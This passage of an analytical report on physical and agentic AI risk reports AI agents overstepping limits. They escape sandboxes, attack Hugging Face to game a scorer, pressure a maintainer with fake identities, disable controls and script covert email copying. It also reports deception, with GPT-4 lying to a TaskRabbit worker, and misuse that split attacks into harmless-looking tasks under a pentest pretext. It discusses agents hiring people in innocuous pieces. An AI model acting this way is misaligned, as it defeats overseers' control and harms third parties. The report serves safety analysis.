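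A robot also has to act in time. A database usually doesn't change while an agent works out its next step, but a pedestrian keeps walking. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on guiding a simulated robot through busy city streets on 36 routes. Each model did every route twice, once with the street frozen while it worked out its next move and once with the street still moving.

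| | Street frozen while the model reasons | Street always moving |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without a collision, hazard or traffic violation | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per trip | 3.3 | 40.7 |

About 84% of the collisions in the moving street happened while the model was still working out what to do. A higher reasoning setting raised the total to 62.0 collisions per trip, even though collisions during the robot's own movements fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9. One model's average response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.4 metres per second to cover more than 70 metres. The extra reasoning that improved answers in ASIMOV-2.0 is therefore dangerous when the surroundings change while the model reasons.

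These figures probably overstate the harm, because many of the collisions seem to have been pedestrians walking into a stationary robot, which real people would more often walk around. Xu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning reduced collisions per 100 metres of progress to about a ninth of the level with prompting alone. Another common solution is to let a fast, simple program handle urgent reactions while a slower model plans. In the Helix robot system, for example, a slower model guides a policy that runs 200 times a second.

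Stopping isn't always safe either. In one of Nowaczyk's examples, an agent that looks after electric vehicles gets an alert about an overheating battery. If any of its checks fails, it takes no action and calls a person. That is a sensible default for software, but the battery may keep heating up while the person reads the message. A robot arm bolted to a table should usually stop when someone comes too close, and Parada says that ER 2 can stop a robot in this situation. But a quadrotor that stops its rotors falls and could hit someone below. The safe response depends on what the machine is doing, so a single off switch may not be enough.

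Testing is also less reliable for robots than for software. Engineers can test a program on an almost exact copy of the system it will run on, although they can't reproduce how future users will behave. A simulated robot only approximates a real one. In RT-Safe, a robot that bumps into a pedestrian while moving loses six seconds and carries on, whereas a real collision might break the robot or injure the person. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, points out that resetting a simulation doesn't show that a robot could recover physically. Tests on real machines are slow and can be destructive. Zhang and colleagues relied mainly on simulation partly because unsafe movements had damaged equipment in their physical tests.

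Robots that run on the same model share its faults, as software agents do, so mistakes that are rare for one robot can be frequent across a fleet. A situation that one household robot meets once in 30 years comes up about once a day in a fleet of 10,000. A faulty update could also make all of them fail within the same hour. But once developers find a fault, they can correct it across the fleet with one update.

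### Why physical harm spreads slowly

Most physical harm stays close to the machine that causes it. Even a drone can fly only as far as its battery allows. Scaling up is slow because someone has to build, transport and charge each additional robot, while copying a program costs almost nothing. Inspect Robots, the free software package that Leet and colleagues used for the doll experiment, had nearly 100,000 downloads in its first three months, but making 100,000 pairs of the arms it controlled would require a factory.

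The delay also gives people time to respond. If a robot arm injures a worker, the factory can switch off its other arms before they do the same, provided they don't all fail at once. A program that deletes files can run on thousands of computers before anyone notices the first loss.

A robot's physical damage is usually limited to its surroundings, but fire and networking are exceptions. A robot that puts a can of compressed air on a burner can start a fire that spreads far beyond its reach. If one program commands a whole fleet, a fault or a hijacker's control can spread through the fleet as fast as software can carry it and cause physical damage at every location. The organiser of Project Fetch stopped a runaway robot dog by grabbing it, but that wouldn't have worked on a car or on a thousand robot dogs in different cities.

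## Misuse: advice, weapons and hijacked machines

Someone who wants to do harm with an AI system needs a way to turn its output into effects. He can carry out its advice himself, connect it to tools or weapons he controls, or take over other people's machines.

| Case | Who supplies the actuators | Example | What limits their number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The attacker, with his own hands | A chatbot explains a laboratory procedure | How many skilled people will take part |
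| Operated tools and weapons | The attacker, who buys, builds or downloads them | An agent breaks into a company's network | For machines, money and operators; for software, very little |
| Hijacked machines | Owners who bought them for other purposes | A hacker takes over delivery robots | How many machines share a security flaw |

### Advice that a person carries out

When a chatbot explains how to do something harmful, the reader still has to carry it out. The developer can't control what the reader physically does, so any protection comes from what the reader lacks, such as knowledge, practical skill, equipment or money. A chatbot can supply much of the knowledge, but it is harder to predict whether it can make up for a lack of practical skill.

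*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Neither group received written procedures or training on the equipment.

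Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The models made no detectable difference, but the trial was too small to rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates, with models to without, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

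The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the people with models succeeded about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

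Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. On computer-based tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them and surpassed experts on several tests. The models often did even better without a novice.

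These results suggest that hands-on skill limits what a chatbot's reader can do, but the laboratory trial makes that limit look larger than it was. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the harder tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people with language models as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and many of these people had also requested wrong materials and used them. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 12 out of 29 (41%).

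Some of the people with flawed plans might have failed in the laboratory anyway, but better models can remove the obstacle created by bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They didn't test the newer models with new novices in a laboratory, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They base this on years of laboratory work rather than an experiment.

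The trial also kept the number of people fixed, whereas in real life advice may change how many people try. If 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of success, one succeeds on average. If advice makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and doubles the number of people who try, the average rises to 2.8. Advice could plausibly lead more people to try, since Hong and colleagues found that language models made it easier for novices to start the tasks.

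A trial with novices is also weak evidence about skilled attackers. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes five cases in which scientists, at least one of them affiliated with a military research institute, sought help from Claude with potentially dangerous biology. These scientists presumably already have practical skills and equipment, so lack of knowledge may be their main obstacle. Anthropic stressed that intent is hard to judge because vaccine researchers often use the same methods.

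Laboratory robots could do work that otherwise requires a skilled person. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a project in which GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, designed experiments for a robotic laboratory in Boston. Over six months the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the project cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40%. People only prepared, loaded and unloaded the supplies. The task suited robots well because it consisted of repeatedly mixing liquids in small plates. Other laboratory work may be much harder to automate.

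An attacker who sends his experiments to a commercial laboratory gains skill and speed, but the laboratory's owner can refuse the order. Changing the type of actuator from a person to a robot therefore removes one obstacle but may add another if the attacker doesn't own the robots.

### An AI that operates the attacker's software

Cyberattackers don't need a laboratory or physical actuators. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude to try to spy on about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic believes the Chinese government sponsored, broke into a handful of them.

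The attackers built a program that connected Claude to ordinary security tools, most of them free to download. The program divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including looking for weaknesses, breaking in and sorting the stolen data by its value. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them.

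In one example in Anthropic's account, Claude worked for one to four hours while its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its plan. At ten minutes for every four hours of work, one operator can supervise 24 agents at once. Claude made thousands of requests, at times several a second, whereas an attacker who only asks for advice has to type every command himself.

The attackers still had to check Claude's work because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For instance, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, although better models may remove it.

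Outsiders can't easily check this account. Anthropic didn't name the victims, and it could see only what the attackers did with Claude. It also argues in the same document that companies need models like Claude to defend themselves. But it had records of what Claude did, so its description of how Claude and its operators divided the work is more credible than its claim that other companies' models probably behave the same way.

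Anthropic couldn't have prevented the campaign by shipping Claude with fewer tools, because the attackers supplied most of the tools themselves. Extra tools also add little once an agent can run commands on a computer, since the agent can then install whatever else it needs. Anthropic did control access to the model, and over ten days it banned the attackers' accounts as it found them. It couldn't have done this if the attackers had run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers.

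### Autonomous weapons and the number of operators

Building more machines costs more than copying programs, and most machines also need people to run them. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without human approval. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI. Some military drones aren't autonomous by this definition because a person still decides whether to attack, even if the drone flies itself to the area.

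The broad definition of misuse used here includes some acts that the laws of war permit, because a soldier who attacks a lawful target does harm on purpose. A government could use the same machines to attack civilians, and a criminal group could use them if it obtained them.

Suppose an army has M drones and P operators, and each operator can handle k drones at once. The number of drones it can use at the same time is

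N = min(M, kP)

An army with 1,000 drones and 100 operators can fly only 100 drones at once if each operator controls one, and buying more drones doesn't help. If software lets each operator handle five, 500 can fly. If the drones need no operators, all 1,000 can fly, and the army can increase the number further by buying more. People still have to build, charge and launch the drones, so autonomy removes only the limit set by the number of operators.

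Ukraine's attack on several Russian air bases in June 2025 shows how much labour remotely piloted drones can require. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine used 117 drones, with as many operators. Three months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer to coordinate small groups of drones, typically three at a time. A crew of three could run an operation that would otherwise have needed nine, so, as the formula describes, the same number of soldiers can run three times as many operations.

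InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports growing concern about the use of lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) mentions growing reports that armed forces are deploying them. But public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack, as A News points out. Drones that coordinate with each other aren't necessarily autonomous weapons, since a person may still approve each attack. A video of a drone hitting a vehicle looks much the same whether or not someone approved the target. A manufacturer's claim that its drone is autonomous is also weak evidence, because the word may refer only to navigation.

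Some military AI systems resemble oracles in that they recommend targets to people but have no weapons of their own. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) gives the examples of Lavender and The Gospel, which, according to journalists, the Israeli army used to identify targets in Gaza.

Even so, an army can gain much of the speed of an autonomous weapon by giving its operators less time to check each target. If each drone proposes a target every ten minutes and an operator takes 30 seconds to check it, she can handle 20 drones. If she takes three seconds, she can handle 200, but she can hardly do more than press a button. Prompt Media also mentions that operators may come to approve a computer's recommendations automatically. A rule that requires human approval therefore limits the number of attacks only if it also ensures that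 people have enough time to check each target.

More drones also mean more mistakes. If software wrongly identifies 2% of its targets, about two of every 100 attacks will be mistaken, or 20 of every 1,000. A person who reviews each target may catch some of these mistakes. With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody reviews the targets, and the operator may not know exactly what it will attack, or when and where.

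### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main talks on limiting these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but humanitarian law already applies to them, so an army that uses them must still distinguish between civilians and combatants.

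On 4 September 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, a group of government experts agreed on possible elements of a future agreement but left open whether it should be legally binding. The treaty's members then met in Geneva from 16 November for their five-yearly review conference. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom. Decisions require consensus, so a few countries were enough to block the proposal. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russia also dragged out the negotiations.

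The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement, but the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) also quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross, which regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The committee wants states to prohibit weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

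Banning weapons that target people would limit what an autonomous system can attack, and requiring human approval would limit how many attacks it can make, regardless of how many motors the weapon has. But a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could get autonomous weapons unless states prohibit them.

### Hijacked machines

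An attacker who takes over other people's machines doesn't have to buy any. In the cases Stein describes, criminals manipulated other people's software agents into transferring cryptocurrency, using actuators that the owners had connected and paid for. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, consider what would happen if attackers could do this with robots. Their analysis for the research organisation RAND assumes the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can. Their argument has four steps:

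1. Robots run on software, so a security flaw can let an attacker control what they do.
2. Many robots share the same software, so one flaw may give access to all of them.
3. AGI could find such flaws and direct many robots at once.
4. As people buy more robots for useful work, an attacker could therefore gain a growing supply of actuators.

The possible harm depends on the attacker. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that an individual might use a hijacked robot to stalk or assault someone with less risk of injury or arrest, and that an organised group might commit such crimes on a large scale. In the worst case, a hostile state uses robots across a country to destroy infrastructure and obstruct the emergency services. They add that a misaligned AGI might do the same without a human attacker, which would be loss of control rather than misuse. They also worry that Chinese companies may come to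 supply many of America's robots, which could give China's government access to them.

They consider robots most dangerous if they combine mobility, dexterity and enough onboard computing to run AGI. Suppose a fixed arm can do 50 different things in one place, and a delivery vehicle can reach 1,000 places but can only drive into things. A robot that could do all 50 things in all 1,000 places would have 50,000 combinations of place and action, far more than the other two put together. Onboard computing would let it choose among them without an attacker steering every movement.

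But the number of things a robot can do is a poor guide to how much damage each one causes. A moving object's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A 1,500-kilogram car at 30 metres per second has 675,000 joules, while a 70-kilogram humanoid walking at 1.5 metres per second has about 79. The car has over 8,000 times as much energy and can kill someone without having hands. Vermeer and colleagues' examples include hijacked cars that cause collisions and heavy drones that crash into crowds. A robot with all three features can cause more kinds of harm, but a machine with only mobility can be deadlier.

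Some current robots have two of the features and part of the third. The Apollo 2 humanoid can walk and tie knots, and a smaller version of the model that controls it can run on a robot itself, but that model is far from AGI. Even GPT-6 Astra is clumsy at handling objects. A hijacker who needed a humanoid to carry out a long and delicate plan would probably fail, but this clumsiness wouldn't hinder one who only needed to make a vehicle accelerate.

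A robot's model might do little to stop a hijacker either, since the six models that Leet and colleagues tested almost never refused instructions that could start a fire. In such cases, the main protection is whatever prevents strangers from giving the robot instructions.

That protection has failed before. In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a moving Jeep over the internet, and its manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in robot dogs and humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree. It allowed someone within Bluetooth range to take full control of a robot, which could then infect other vulnerable robots nearby. Both were research demonstrations rather than attacks, but they support the first two steps of RAND's argument and didn't require AGI. The third step, in which an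 AI finds such flaws and coordinates a whole country's robots, remains hypothetical.

When many robots share a flaw, hijacking them can cost an attacker less per machine than buying drones. If drones cost $1,000 each, 10,000 of them cost $10 million. If it costs $1 million to find a flaw that 10,000 robots share, each robot costs the attacker $100, and that figure falls whenever someone buys another robot with the same flaw. But if the manufacturer fixes the flaw, the attacker may lose all 10,000 robots at once, a risk he doesn't face with drones he owns.

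The type of robot affects how useful a hijacked fleet is to an attacker. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, and they recommend giving robots only the capabilities their work requires. An attacker who hijacked a million vacuum cleaners with cameras might be able to spy on a million homes, but couldn't use them to open the front doors.

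While robots are connected to the internet, onboard computing may matter less than RAND's analysis suggests, because a hijacker could run a large model elsewhere and send its commands to the robot. But the owner or mobile network operator could then stop the robot by cutting the connection. If the robot can run a capable model itself, it can keep following the attacker's instructions after it is disconnected, and someone would have to disable it physically.

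## Loss of control: the actuators a system is given and those it can reach

A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues something its operators didn't intend, can do harm with whatever they have already connected to it, whereas a hijacker first has to take over someone else's machine. Giving a misaligned system fewer actuators might limit the damage it does before anyone stops it, and might also make it easier to stop.

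If a system does damage at a rate r, and people take a time t to stop it, the total damage is

D = r × t

Suppose a misaligned agent at a bank steals $100 an hour from each account it can use, and staff take six hours to stop it. It steals $600 with one account and $3,000 with five. If it has only one account but can also switch off the fraud alarm, so that staff take 60 hours to stop it, it steals $6,000, twice as much as with five accounts and a working alarm.

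Most actuators affect only how fast a system can do damage. The ones that affect how long the damage continues act on the supervisors or their equipment, such as the power to edit activity logs, lock out other users or copy files to an outside server. If a system runs in one place, its operators can stop it by cutting the power. If it has copied itself to ten places, and the operators have an independent 95% chance of finding and shutting down each copy, they have only about a 60% chance of shutting down all ten. The number of actuators is therefore a better guide to how fast a system can do damage than to how easily people can stop it.

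### The premise that a system stays within its grant

Both claims assume that the system uses only the actuators its operators granted. The actuators it can reach always include these, and both claims assume that they include few others.

To work out R, an assessor would start with G, add every actuator the system could gain by using those it already has, and repeat until there were no more to add. A chatbot, for example, starts with only its readers as actuators. If a reader runs a program the chatbot has written, the chatbot gains that reader's computer, and through the computer it may gain a website or a payment account.

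R can differ between models given the same tools, because each step takes skill, time and a tendency to try. Nobody can list R completely, because it includes undiscovered weaknesses.

The opposing view is that a capable system can use a limited actuator to gain others that let it do more. If so, removing actuators may only delay a system that is trying to get more of them.

Suppose there are three obstacles between a sandbox and the internet, and an agent has a 1% chance of overcoming each. A single agent has a one in a million chance of getting through all three. If 1,000 agents try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1%. But if they share what they learn, so that each can start from the furthest point any of them has reached, each obstacle needs only one success in 1,000 attempts, and the chance of overcoming all three rises to about 99.99%. A way for agents to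 contact each other can therefore matter more than any other actuator, even though it has no direct effect on the outside world.

Several things could limit a system's ability to reach more actuators. Its outputs may give it no way to reach them, as when an oracle can only choose from a list of harmless answers. It may lack the necessary skill, although this protection weakens as models improve. It may not try, either because training has taught it to respect limits or because its task is easy enough to do within them. Finally, whoever controls an actuator may refuse access, as when an administrator turns down a request.

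### Three incidents from the summer of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Later that month, agents tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took actions against real people and organisations, which AISI describes in its *Incident Report*. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* covers a third incident, which took place in an OpenAI training run on 20 September.

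| Incident | What the operators granted | What the agents reached | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Sandboxes and an internal service for installing software, with no internet access and no contact between agents | Each other, the internet, dozens of Hugging Face servers and an OpenAI research cluster | Agents took credentials and limited private data, and made some private test data public |
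| AISI tests, 25 to 28 July | Sandboxes with open internet access | Public software projects and the people who maintain them | None found |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | A search tool and a stored copy of the web | A public chatbot on the live internet | None reported |

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July incident is the strongest evidence for the widening hypothesis. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent each other over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at the safety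 organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it.

The agents divided up the work. Some looked for flaws, others searched for credentials, and one assigned hundreds of tasks to other agents. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a long time. Sharing had the same effect in the example of the three obstacles, although the real agents also got in each other's way.

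The agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks, and they wanted to make a cheat look like a proper solution. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were worried about.

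OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, and most never joined the attack. A few that found the discussion declined to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. But among 533 agents active on the message board as the attack accelerated, over 90% quickly joined. Agents' willingness to stay within limits therefore varied with what other agents were doing, which an assessor who tests one agent at a time would miss.

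The unused safeguards might have helped prevent the incident. In later tests of the same kind, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made these estimates itself, knowing what had happened, so they probably overstate the safeguards' effectiveness. Even so, they suggest that R depends on more than a model's skill.

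Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes Stuart Russell, the textbook author, who said in November that OpenAI lost control of a big part of its own computing infrastructure. The article also gives a UN scientific panel's definition, under which people have lost control if they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The incident fits that definition well. It fits less well under a stricter definition that requires people to be unable to stop the system at all, because OpenAI stopped the runs after its monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. But the break-in at Hugging Face had begun eight days earlier, and OpenAI could not stop the attack during that time because it did not know about it.

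In a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. Both descriptions rest on the expectation that later agents will be more capable, since these agents did limited harm and stopped when OpenAI ended their runs.

### The AISI tests

AISI's tests provide weaker support for the widening hypothesis, because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access to measure what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. No agent broke out of its sandbox, but AISI hadn't expected agents to use the internet to target people who had nothing to do with the test.

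Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so the figures break down as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
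| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The samples are small, and several of the actions came from a single agent in one long series. Still, the models were given the same actuators and used them very differently. An assessor who knew only that an agent had a sandbox and an internet connection couldn't have predicted whether it would stay within its task.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to accept it. The agent had gone from a digital actuator to a human one, and the attempt failed because the maintainer, whose job included checking code from strangers, refused. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

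AISI doesn't yet know to what extent the agents mistook the outside world for part of the test. Some had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible within its limits, which may have pushed them to go beyond them, but others acted the same way with correct instructions. The institute also admits that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved and could reach more with the same access.

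### The training run of 20 September

The September incident was much smaller. An agent had to identify a blogger from a few clues, using a search tool and a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it reached a chatbot on the live internet and sent it a test question and 18 others. Of those 18, 14 contained clues from the task and four asked for ways to search the web or get a wider connection. Those four closely fit the widening hypothesis because the agent was using a very narrow channel to ask for a broader one.

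According to Business Standard, OpenAI wrote that its "safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. OpenAI's safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to reach the internet. Monitoring did detect this attempt, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

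According to OpenAI, the training already penalised this behaviour correctly, but the agent did it anyway. A penalty can make a behaviour rarer without removing it, so the low rate of such attempts in one test doesn't guarantee that, over many runs, a model will stay within the access it was granted. OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October with offline environments, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

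### Reports from the autumn

Most of the reports that followed also concern agents under test. In October, the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents to find official answers to mathematics problems, though no such answers existed, and repeatedly told them never to give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that on 20 October about 40 of these agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark in question. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests to Epoch's decoy and 487 messages to its staff, posing as Epoch employees in some of them. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch hasn't verified this.

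Trajectory Labs then moved the test to a copy of the website, but some agents still reached the real one. A later version removed the network entirely, which left the agents no way to reach Epoch. In all three completed runs, they still disabled a mock control that was meant to keep the connection closed. This supports the idea that an output with no real connection to the outside limits how far an agent can widen its set of actuators, even when the agent works against that limit.

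The clearest harm to an uninvolved company came from an agent that wasn't run by an AI developer. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) describes a breach at WorkOS, which sells software infrastructure to developers. A security researcher was testing an agent that looks for security flaws, and it left its isolated environment, got into an internal sales tool and retrieved customer records in bulk. The first confirmed access was on 25 October, and WorkOS noticed on 30 October. The claim that the agent escaped comes from the researcher, who had an obvious interest in showing that he meant no harm. If he is wrong or lying, this was misuse and isn't evidence about loss of control.

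In another case, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent didn't run the scripts or send any email.

Agents may also have expanded their outputs in other cases that nobody announced. In September, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reported about 18,000 public posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, although their developers had blocked them from writing to the internet. The researchers who found the posts believe that OpenAI knew about them and didn't say so.

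These cases show that capable agents sometimes reach actuators nobody granted them, but how often this happens in ordinary use is much less clear. Developers had given many of the agents impossible tasks or weaker safeguards, and cases where an agent stays in its sandbox go unreported. But ordinary users also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities for unwanted actions. During limited internal use, one such model failed in ways that pre-release tests hadn't caught, and the company paused access to it.

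### Hiring people

An agent that can send messages and payments can hire people to do anything they are willing to do for money. The persuasion experiments tested whether AI can change people's minds, which an employer doesn't usually need to do. A courier, for example, delivers a parcel for pay and seldom asks why it is being sent.

Testers saw an early example in 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4. They helped the model use the freelance platform TaskRabbit, where it got a worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight.

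RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, offers agents a more direct route. People list their skills and rates, and agents can hire them for physical errands such as collecting a package. The site claimed tens of thousands of sign-ups within days. Sign-ups show that people are willing to work, but not that agents have hired them. When Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, looked for jobs there, he found agents seeking publicity for AI start-ups. There is little public evidence of agents using the site to organise complicated physical work, and even when a task was completed, a person may have been behind the request.

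A worker who understood a harmful plan would usually refuse. An agent could avoid refusals by dividing the plan into errands that each look harmless. Suppose a worker who sees the whole plan agrees 1% of the time, but a worker who sees one of five errands agrees 95% of the time. The chance that all five workers agree is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The agent would still need money and accounts, and banks check the identity of their customers. It would also have to notice when a worker did the job badly or not at all.

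In AISI's tests, the maintainer could refuse because he could see the code and was responsible for checking it. A hired worker may not have that information or responsibility. Some agents seem to apply a separate limit to influencing people. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another rejected the idea as manipulation, although both were already involved in breaking into a company's servers.

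In English and American criminal law, a person who gets someone else to commit a crime unknowingly can be guilty as if he had done it himself, while the "innocent agent" usually isn't guilty. It can be hard to decide what that person knew. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia. Both said they thought they were filming a prank. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against one, and the other pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

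If a person directs the AI, this doctrine can apply to them. It is harder to apply to loss of control, because there may be nobody who intended the crime. An AI system isn't a legal person, so a court can't convict it. The victim could sue the operator, the developer or the hiring platform for negligence, but would normally have to show that the company should have foreseen the danger and failed to take reasonable care. The incidents of 2026 make it harder for companies to claim that they couldn't have foreseen agents acting beyond their instructions. An individual worker's liability depends on whether the errand should have made a reasonable person suspicious, which is less likely if the agent divides the work well.

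### Can an AI without robots do without people?

Some people take comfort from an AI system's dependence on physical work. The argument goes as follows:

1. An AI system runs on chips, which need electricity, cooling and replacement parts.
2. Making chips, supplying power and repairing machines all require physical work.
3. People do most of this work, and today's robots couldn't take it over.
4. An AI that killed or permanently alienated people would therefore soon stop running.
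5. Until robots can do the work, an AI that wants to survive has a reason to keep people alive and cooperative.

The first three premises are sound for now. Even GPT-6 Astra failed almost all the precision tasks in the simulated robot tests. The power supply is probably the tightest constraint. If a tenth of a data centre's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, almost half of the original chips would still work after seven years. But many power stations would run out of fuel or break down much sooner without their crews.

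A 2025 RAND report on whether AI could cause human extinction, co-written by Michael Vermeer, treats AI's dependence on human maintainers as a real obstacle. The capabilities it lists as necessary include running without those maintainers, gaining access to important physical systems, and persuading or deceiving people. Self-sufficiency is therefore a useful milestone to watch, because an AI that no longer needs maintainers has one less reason to keep people alive.

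However, the argument implies only that an AI has a reason to keep workers, not that it has a reason to obey them. Yudkowsky has described an AI that gets a crucial laboratory step done by paying or persuading someone who doesn't know he is dealing with an AI. An AI could keep a power station running in the same way. An electrician who is paid on time may not know who ultimately gives the orders, and if he finds out and leaves, the AI may be able to hire another. People would have real leverage only if enough of them refused at the same time, which requires them to know what is happening and agree that it is bad.

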